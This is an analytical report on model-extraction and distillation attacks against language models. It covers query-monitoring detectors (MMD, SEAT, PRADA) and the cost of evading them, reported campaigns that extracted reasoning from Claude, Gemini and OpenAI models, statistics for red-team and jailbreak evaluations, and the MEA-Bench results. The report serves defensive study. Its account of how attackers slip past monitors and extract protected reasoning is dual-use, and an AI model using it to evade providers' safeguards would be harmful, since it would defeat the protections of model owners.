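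SEAT, from 2021, flags an account whose queries include too many similar pairs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes it as assuming that extraction queries often differ from legitimate ones in how they resemble one another. SEAT and PRADA each depend on the attacker's queries forming a particular pattern. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to attacks that copy a model using natural images, and *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the same weakness for SEAT.

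Neither detector worked on text in its original form. Liu and colleagues found that PRADA flagged 51.6% of legitimate users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than tossing a coin. SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. The researchers then adapted both to use the same embeddings, windows and legitimate reference data as their own detector. They also tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic while allowing for its normal spread:

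| Detector | False positives | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also wrongly flagged one in seven legitimate windows. On five combinations, lowering MMD's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile also raised detection at 5% from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from 0.0% to 1.6%.

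When the adapted version of SEAT raised an alarm only for too many similar pairs, as its premise suggests, it detected 64.3% of windows that consisted entirely of attack queries. It detected all of them when it also raised an alarm for too few similar pairs. In roughly a third of those windows, then, the attack queries were more varied than ordinary traffic, and a detector that looks only for repetition would miss them.

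### What evasion cost the attacker

In one test, Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to resemble legitimate users. The target was a model trained on the SST-2 dataset to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers compared an existing extraction method with two variants that favoured queries closer to legitimate traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the window, the detection rate was 84% for the existing method, 70% for one variant and 78% for the other. At 10% and above, the detector caught all three every time.

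Avoiding detection reduced the surrogate model's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4% with the variant that was harder to detect, and to 67.1% with the other. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the original attack's gain over guessing.

Results from one dataset are not enough to tell how much attackers generally give up to evade detection. The drop in detection is also uncertain. If each figure comes from 50 windows, as in the main tests, the number caught fell from 42 to 35, and chance could explain much of that difference. In the main tests, detection of the original attack on this dataset averaged 94.7% over three runs, about ten points above the starting figure here.

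The choice of dataset matters too. The attacker's Wikipedia text was very different from film reviews, so making the queries resemble legitimate traffic meant giving up many useful ones. The attacker has much less to give up where attack and legitimate queries already overlap, as in the combinations with 4% detection. A general-purpose assistant also receives questions on almost every subject and has many more abilities to copy than a film-review classifier. The researchers tried only two variants, and they say that stronger adaptive attackers could do better.

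*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) provides a second measurement, from simulated campaigns to extract mathematical skill. Campaigns that escaped every detector transferred at most 42% as much of that skill as an easily detected one. Evading detection made extraction less effective in both studies, although each used a small surrogate and a narrow measure of its learning.

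### Legitimate users who look like attackers

A company choosing between AI models may run thousands of test questions through each of them. Khilar simulated groups of legitimate users who sent a standard set of mathematics problems from three or ten accounts. A detector designed to catch coordinated extraction flagged them in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged real copying. Both kinds of sender submitted much the same queries but would use the answers differently. A provider could approve known testers in advance, but it would have to verify who they were.

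Khilar also tested the MMD detector on real chat traffic grouped by week. With a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks without an attack, it gave them in 11.6%. A service that receives a million queries a day fills about 667 windows of 1,500 queries. It would get two false alarms a day at a false positive rate of 0.3% and 77 at a rate of 11.6%.

This is partly because Liu and colleagues drew their legitimate test windows from the same collections of text as the reference data. Real users change what they ask about from week to week, and a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problem. Windows from the same week share such events, so testing more of them adds little information. Khilar gives the example of 960 windows from 24 weeks with no false alarms. The true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.3% if the windows were independent, but it could be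 as high as 12% because only the weeks are independent.

Coordinated accounts are harder to find when they are a small part of the traffic. When they made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that reliably detected them with an acceptable rate of false alarms. Detectors can also miss queries drawn from ordinary users' own text. An alarm on mixed traffic does not by itself show which accounts to investigate. When one of Khilar's detectors correctly raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it singled out belonged to the attacker, but it singled out only 12–31% of the attacker's accounts. Yao and colleagues identified cooperating clients with over 91% accuracy, but they worked with image classifiers and had access to the model's internal features and training data. Query monitoring is more useful alongside other evidence, such as payment and network records that link accounts.

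### Keeping the reference data current and clean

Traffic drifts, so a threshold goes out of date. In Khilar's data, thresholds set once on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks, against an intended 1%. The obvious remedy is to update the reference data regularly, but new data may contain attack queries that nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack queries to the legitimate reference data:

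| Attack queries in reference data | False positives | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If attack queries make up a share c of the reference data and a share ρ of the window, the expected MMD² is proportional to (ρ − c)². A window with the same share of attack queries as the reference therefore gives no signal, which is why detection fails when both shares are 5% or both are 10%. A clean window is as far from a reference with 5% contamination as a window with 5% attack queries is from a clean reference, so the detector flags the two at nearly the same rate, 62.7% and 59.7%.

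A provider therefore has to choose between reference data that may be stale and data that may be contaminated. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries, controlling what enters it, and regularly checking the threshold against recent traffic. Someone still has to decide which recent queries are legitimate, so these steps don't remove the dilemma.

Monitoring queries as a group also requires storing them. AdvGuard needs only the queries from one session, and it periodically clears its graph, which risks losing track of a slow attack. The MMD detector needs a store of past queries from many users. Finding coordinated accounts requires comparing query histories, including those of people uninvolved in an attack. At a clinic, those histories would include questions about symptoms and diagnoses. Liu and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, restricting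 who can see it and limiting how long it is kept. They also recommend having a person review any decision to act against a user and allowing the user to appeal.

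## Large extraction campaigns reported by AI companies and governments

The detectors in the last section were tested mostly on simulated attackers. During 2026, AI companies and US agencies described real campaigns, the largest with millions of queries. All of them tried to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher).

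According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Anthropic, which develops Claude, objects when a competitor distils Claude without permission. AI companies call this illicit or adversarial distillation, though the training works the same way whether or not the model's owner has agreed to it.

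### Why copying abilities takes so many queries

An attacker who wants a student model with general ability needs enough questions on every subject. A student trained on answers to fifty thousand questions about tax law might give decent tax advice, but it won't learn to repair a program from them. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training.

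Attackers sometimes want other things more than the model's answers. Anthropic reports that they also collect tens of thousands of different tasks for the student model to practise on through reinforcement learning, and that some used Claude to grade answers. Grading queries probably share much of their structure but differ in the answer to be graded.

Many attackers want the teacher's reasoning most of all. Current models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies usually show customers only a summary. Anthropic tested how much less a student learns from summaries than from full reasoning, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarised reasoning.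 The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much the summaries taught it. OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet.

### Google's and Anthropic's reports of February 2026

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, which suggested to Google that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name the attacker or publish a figure for how much they obtained. Google attributes attacks of this kind to researchers and private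 companies around the world.

Anthropic's report, published eleven days later, accused three Chinese AI developers by name. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
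| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. The average is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic did not disclose the period or Claude's total traffic, so outsiders can't calculate what share came from these accounts. That share largely determines whether a detector that judges whole traffic windows could have found the accounts.

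Anthropic says the traffic differed from normal use in its volume, its repetitive structure and its concentration on a few valuable abilities. One prompt might look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts did not. The accounts linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic, which rewording the prompts would not have hidden.

The company responded with classifiers, tools for finding coordinated accounts, stricter identity checks for some types of account, and information exchanges with other companies and the authorities. It published no measure of how well these worked. The number of banned accounts would be a poor measure because new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and security.

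### The joint advisory of September 2026

In an April memorandum, the White House concluded that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale extraction campaigns, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

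In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Establishing that would take a comparison with similar models trained without the extracted data, not just a token count.

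The agencies advise companies to look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks. Their specific examples all concern volume: heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and throughput typical of a large business. A legitimate company that moves its software to a new AI provider could match all three.

They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less for training. Google likewise mentions defences that can degrade a student model's performance. Customers flagged by mistake may rely on a slightly worse answer without ever learning of the error, whereas a blocked customer knows about the block and can appeal.

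Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with public facts. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem to have come out after that period, and R1 appeared in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to download, so training on its answers doesn't require querying OpenAI. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are reasons not to treat every item on the lists as established.

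### OpenAI's account of a campaign in July

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. The operators got the models to reproduce the reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

An attacker can spread an extraction campaign across many accounts, with only a few prompts from each. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user, far fewer than AdvGuard needs to judge a session's queries as a group. OpenAI could recognise the campaign because prompts from different accounts shared a pattern.

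The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had "fully disrupted" the operation. The earliest activity dates from the beginning of that month. It is unclear whether OpenAI recognised that activity at the time or found it later in its records, so the four-week gap may overstate how long detection took. The shutdown date also does not show how much reasoning the operators had already collected.

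OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw that had exposed the reasoning. Of these measures, the fix is the least affected by varied prompts, because it should stop any prompt that relies on the flaw, regardless of wording. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which independently supports the claim that such an attack was possible, but not any claim about who carried it out.

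### What the reported reductions measure

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested the company's defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

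The two versions agree arithmetically, but reasoning tokens are only part of what a distiller can collect. Anyone with an account can still get final answers and summaries, and a student model can learn from those too. The range also covers a tenfold difference in how many reasoning tokens distillers can still extract. If they used to extract a billion a month, a 90% reduction leaves them 100 million and a 99% reduction leaves them 10 million.

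Outsiders cannot check the earlier level of extraction used for comparison. If Anthropic counts only the extraction it detects, the true percentage reduction could be smaller. Suppose it detected 1,000 million extracted tokens a month before the change and 50 million afterwards, a fall of 95%. If another 200 million a month went undetected in both periods, the total fell from 1,200 million to 250 million, or by 79%.

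Several measures took effect at about the same time, so it is difficult to credit any one of them. According to 许, Anthropic restricted access to the reasoning, added a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and imposed tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began. Since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard involved has a false positive rate below 0.1%. The announcement came 18 days later, too soon to tell whether the charge would discourage attackers for long.

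Anthropic acknowledged that its defenses caused problems for legitimate users. Some developers had to update their software. The classifier, whose own false positive rate is under 0.1%, still blocks some innocent requests. If that rate is per request, a million legitimate requests could lead to up to 1,000 wrongful blocks, and some of those customers would pay for a request that Anthropic had refused. The company also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It warned that distillers could move to models with weaker protection, so extraction from Claude could fall without falling across the industry.

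OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a layered approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In the company's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. 新智元 adds that six AI models played the attackers and used a range of attacks.

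This is an attack success rate in a test, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure, which is an estimate of data lost to real attackers. If each attempt is one query, an attacker needs about two attempts per success at 54.0% and 500 at 0.2%. At the lower rate, 100,000 queries would still succeed about 200 times. An average can also hide one kind of attack that works much more often than the rest, and a determined attacker would concentrate on it.

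新智元 also reports that OpenAI bans thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of accounts in coordinated networks each week. These numbers measure enforcement, and they could rise because detection has improved or because there are more attackers.

### Varied prompts, or many similar ones

Google's report shows the clearest sign of variety, as the breadth of the questions was a clue to the attacker's purpose. Anthropic's February report describes almost the opposite, a large volume of prompts that covered a few areas and followed a common pattern. The July campaign that OpenAI reported also came to light through a pattern shared by many users. Overall, the reports are better evidence of volume and coordination than of a deliberate effort to vary prompts.

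The content of the queries must still have varied a good deal, because sending the same question 13 million times would teach a student model almost nothing. The prompts shared a structure or a way of trying to obtain reasoning. In the terms used earlier, these campaigns seem to have varied in topic much more than in approach. This is an inference from a few sentences of description. In February, neither Google nor Anthropic published the prompts or any measurement of their variety.

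Reported campaigns are also a biased sample, because companies can report only the campaigns they notice, and repetition makes a campaign easier to notice. A campaign with more varied prompts, fewer accounts or less traffic might never appear in a report. The public record could therefore make attackers look more repetitive than they are.

### Attribution and the limits of legitimate use

Anthropic said it had linked each of the February campaigns to a company with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. Outsiders can look up the profiles and plans but not the metadata. The report includes no response from the three companies.

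OpenAI was more cautious about the extent of the July campaign. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it did not know whether all the activity was related. It was no more open about the evidence. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link and, when asked, declined to share more "for security reasons". He had also asked Moonshot AI for comment by the time his article appeared.

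Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies all accuse Moonshot AI, which is some evidence against it. But the three accusations may not be independent, since Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other AI companies and with the authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and in its February report Anthropic presents distillation as an argument for the export controls it already supported. Keeping the exact detection signals secret is reasonable because publishing them would help attackers avoid them, but it also leaves the public unable to tell a strong attribution from a weak one.

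Critics question how clear the line is between use and abuse. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2 writes that its Olmo models, which several of the memorisation studies used, are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. He thinks most start-ups and less wealthy research groups have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. He also quotes Elon Musk, who was asked in his court case against OpenAI whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology and answered, "Partly." The joint advisory lists xAI's model, Grok, among the victims of Chinese distillation.

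Others found the complaint hard to take seriously. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, includes the joke "How the turn tables" in his headline, presumably because AI companies have trained on other people's work without asking. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but it doesn't settle whether the campaigns took place or address the companies' safety argument that a student model can acquire a teacher model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

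The largest campaigns are easier to judge than a university group that trains a small model on a few thousand answers, because they involve fraudulent accounts and a breach of the terms of service. For a detector, though, the two may differ mainly in quantity. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the companies' efforts against misuse in general had had mixed success, and that the companies must weigh prevention against easy access to their products. To stop distillation by small groups, a provider would have to set its thresholds low enough to catch many ordinary customers as well.

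## Measuring resistance to varied prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things when they reported on their defences. Testers mainly use three measures: the share of queries that succeed, the chance of at least one success within the query budget, and coverage. The same defences can rank differently on each measure, even when a single tester compares them.

### One example, three counts

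Suppose the clinic stores 200 patient records and tries three defences, each against many separate attacks:

- **Filter** blocks 98% of queries at random. Each query that gets through obtains one record the attacker doesn't yet have.
- **Refusal** withstands nine attacks out of ten completely. In the tenth, every query obtains a new record.
- **Isolation** puts 199 of the records out of reach. Queries obtain the remaining record 30% of the time.

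The success rate per query is 2% with Filter, 10% with Refusal and 30% with Isolation. The other two counts depend on how many queries the attacker sends:

| Queries | Any leak: Filter | Any leak: Refusal | Any leak: Isolation | Coverage: Filter | Coverage: Refusal | Coverage: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 97% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.49% |
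| 100 | 87% | 10% | 100% | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

With Filter, for example, the chance of at least one leak in n queries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. A hundred queries extract two records on average, or 1% of the store.

At 100 queries, each defence is best on one measure. Filter has the lowest success rate per query, Refusal has the lowest chance of any leak, and Isolation has the lowest coverage. A clinic for which one exposed patient file is a serious breach should prefer Refusal. A publisher protecting a large archive could accept losing one document and choose Isolation. The success rate per query mainly shows how many queries an attacker has to pay for to get one success.

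Testers should report the most successful attack as well as the mean, because an average can hide a serious leak. The 5% mean coverage under refusal comes from nine attacks that recover nothing and one that recovers half the store.

### Why results need a curve

The ranking changes with the query budget. Filter is less likely than Refusal to leak anything with a budget of up to five queries, but more likely with six or more. Isolation has the worst coverage after one query and the best after 100. A tester who reports results for only one budget therefore effectively chooses which system ranks first. Plotting results across budgets avoids this and lets readers find the result for the number of queries their own service allows.

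Comparing success rates from attacks that had different numbers of attempts is misleading, but it happens in published work. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older method on the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the newer method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the older one had only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

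They also sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered, 50 times each. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, although a different judge assessed success. Many of the requests were fairly harmless, which made success easier in both cases. Even so, much of the apparent benefit of a clever prompt may come from the number of attempts. A test of varied prompts therefore needs a comparison run that repeats one prompt the same number of times.

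As with memorised passages, the average success rate per query does not determine how many requests will succeed at least once. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, making the model's word choice more random left the average at about 20% over most of the range but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

### What 300 clean results prove

Now suppose a defence faces 300 prompts and none obtains anything. If each prompt has the same chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of no success in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

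(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the limit is 0.99%, or about 1%. For small rates, 3/n is a good approximation.

If p is exactly at the 1% limit, an attacker who sends another 300 independent prompts still has a 95% chance of at least one success. Rarer failures take many more trials to detect. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a tester needs almost 30,000 independent trials for a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

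The 300 prompts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose they consist of ten families of 30, and a defence that stops one member of a family stops them all. The other 29 prompts in each family then add no information, so the test has ten independent trials. If no prompt succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of families that would get through is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

Most real sets fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe how strongly outcomes within a group agree by a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for identical ones. With m prompts per family, the effective number of trials is roughly

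n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 300 prompts in families of 30, a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1 reduces the effective number of prompts to 77 and raises the limit to about 3.8%. Kaur warns that putting an effective number into the formula is an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every outcome is the same. Running the same prompts without the defence could provide an estimate, although the defence may change how outcomes cluster.

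Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how far standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts. They took four sets of prompts from the security-testing tool Garak, grouped the prompts in each set by embedding, and ran them on two small models. The standard methods overstated the number by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For 300 clean results, that would put the limit between 1.3% and 5.4%. Because the groups are based on similar meaning, prompts that use the same approach on different topics may fall into different groups, so the true overstatement could be larger.

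Grouping can also change how two models compare. On one of the four sets, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time against one model and 21% against the other when every prompt counted equally, but 26% and 24% when every group did. Most of the apparent difference came from groups with many similar prompts.

When a test samples several answers per prompt, the share of prompts that elicit harm can differ from the share of answers that are harmful. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can elicit harm (0.33–3.09%, with 95% confidence), but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

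Both the 1% and the 26% limit assume that the scorer catches every leak. If it catches only half, the 1% limit becomes 2%. Both limits also assume that the tested prompts or families represent future attacks. This is the hardest assumption to defend, because testers choose families they know and attackers look for untested ones. If the tested families are unrepresentative, a clean result sets no limit on future attacks. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weak evidence about real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users rather than attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

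### Fixed lists, held-out families and adaptive tests

Testing with a fixed list of prompts takes few resources and gives repeatable results. It is useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, or for comparing two versions of a system. Passing the test shows only that the system resists those prompts, and perhaps close variants. If the developers have seen the list, they may have trained the defence on it.

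Holding out prompts addresses that problem only if the tester holds out whole families. A random split puts rewordings of the same prompt in both halves, so the defence is tested on material it has practically seen before. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to leak a model's hidden context on different kinds of novelty separately. With one model, the detector's AUC was 0.990 on familiar material, 0.985 on new content, 0.978 on new attacks and 0.972 on the strictest split. The small drop suggests that the detector had learned more than the wording of its training examples.

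The number of held-out families limits what such a test can show. AdvGuard, for instance, recognised all four families when each was held out in turn, but with only four trials, the share of new families it would miss could still be as high as 53%. The held-out families also come from published attacks, and a future attacker may use something that is not yet in any collection.

An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), a study of training-data privacy, describes it as measuring whether information still leaks once the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack, whereas a fixed test measures only whether a given attack still works. An attacker who only reacts to refusals is weaker than one who also knows how the defence works, so the tester should report which kind was used. Studies including *The Attacker Moves Second*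 (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that performed well on fixed lists often did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

One success in an adaptive test proves that a weakness exists, but a failure proves less because a more skilled attacker or a larger budget might have succeeded. The number of queries also overstates how much evidence a failure provides. Kaur counts an attack in which each query depends on the previous answers as one trial, even if it contains a hundred queries. A second trial has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. If five such attacks fail, the upper limit on the success rate of further attacks of the same kind is 45%.

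A failed attack is informative only if the same attacker would probably have succeeded against a weak system. Suppose a team breaks into 90% of weak systems and 10% of resistant ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a resistant system as against a weak one. If it instead breaks into 85% of resistant systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against them, and a failure is weak evidence of resistance. Testers can measure the success rate on weak systems by running the same attack on a system known to be vulnerable. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report the result.

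Adaptive tests are also expensive, so some defences may not get one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence for which its budget did not allow this.

### MEA-Bench: matched tests of model copying

Studies of how to copy a model's abilities have used different models, data and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues released MEA-Bench, which compares six attacks and ten defences under matched conditions. Its lead author also led the work on the MMD detector, one of the ten defences.

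Four of the attacks (SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD) draw queries from a common pool, which is 80% real users' prompts and 20% questions from public datasets. Model Leeching puts queries from the pool into templates. QEDKS generates its own queries from templates and follow-up questions. The attacks also train the surrogate model in different ways.

The standard budget was 1,000 queries, and the attacker received only text. To compare attacks, the researchers copied Llama 3.3 70B into a surrogate that started as Llama 3.1 8B. They measured average accuracy on six tasks, fidelity (how closely the surrogate's answers resembled the target's) and repetition (the share of four-word sequences that repeated earlier ones in the same answer):

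| Attack | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Model Leeching ties for first place in accuracy but comes last in fidelity. It trains the surrogate only on the extracted answer text, so the surrogate can solve similar tasks without sounding like the target. GAD has the lowest average accuracy but the highest score on school mathematics (86%). A company worried about a rival's mathematical ability would rank these attacks differently from one worried about others imitating its assistant's style.

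Four of the attacks also ran with budgets of 100 and 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Accuracy: 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

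Only SODA gained accuracy at each step, and by very little. Extra answers may still help an attacker. For SeqKD and SODA, the 10,000 queries include the 1,000, so the larger set cannot contain less information. Their loss of fidelity must come from the training, and the researchers did not tune its settings for each budget. The surrogates scored about as well after 100 queries as after 1,000, so most of their accuracy probably came from the model they started from. A weaker starting model might show a clearer benefit from more queries.

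The defence tests used a different pair, with Qwen2.5 72B as the target and Qwen2.5 7B as the starting surrogate. Three of the ten defences detect suspicious queries. The researchers set their thresholds on ordinary traffic and then tested them on batches of 50 queries:

| Detector | Generated queries (QEDKS) detected | Pool queries (SeqKD) detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
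| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT recognised the generated queries but missed almost all of those sampled from the pool. A detector that judges only the queries has little evidence of an attack when they are mostly ordinary users' own prompts. The false positive rates are very uncertain because they are based on only four batches of legitimate queries. PRADA's 25% means that it wrongly flagged one batch. Even if the batches are independent, no false alarms in four batches is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%.

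Three other defences alter the target's answers to make them less useful for training. Their effect depended on the attack. ADS, for example, cut the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% but raised the SODA surrogate's from 57.7% to 58.3%. No other combination of defence and attack changed accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

Three more methods hide a statistical signal in the answers so the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. The signal often failed to carry over to the trained model. With QEDKS, the detector for a method called Radioactivity reported strong evidence of a signal in the surrogate trained on marked answers, but almost equally strong evidence in one trained on unmarked answers. Without the unmarked surrogate for comparison, the test would have counted this false alarm as a success.

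The remaining defence, DuFFin, judges whether a finished model is a copy by comparing its answers with the target's. In 12 pairs, each with one copy and one supposedly unrelated model, DuFFin gave the copy the higher score only twice. However, three of the four unrelated models were also from the Qwen family, so they may resemble the target for reasons other than copying.

The tests also covered attackers who rewrite the answers before training to remove any hidden signal. Rewriting reduced fidelity by more than half in every case. In the clearest case, translating the answers into French and back cut accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%. Most of these tests could not show whether rewriting defeats the defences, because the signal had not clearly reached the surrogate even without rewriting.

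### What counts as a leak

The measured amount of leakage depends on whether a test counts only exact copies or also nearly exact copies and paraphrases. Cooper and colleagues found that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was recoverable within 100,000 attempts when they counted only exact copies, and at least 18.7% when they allowed differences of up to five tokens in a 50-token passage.

Word-overlap scores work poorly for long system prompts, according to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), because common words and repeated sections can inflate them. The scores can also understate a leak. If the shop assistant's hidden instructions run to 500 words, an answer that copies 499 of them but gets the refund limit wrong scores almost perfectly, while an answer that contains only the correct limit scores close to zero, even though the limit is what the customer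 wanted. The paper proposes checking for the prompt's important terms and rules, and measuring how much the extracted text helps in a later attack.

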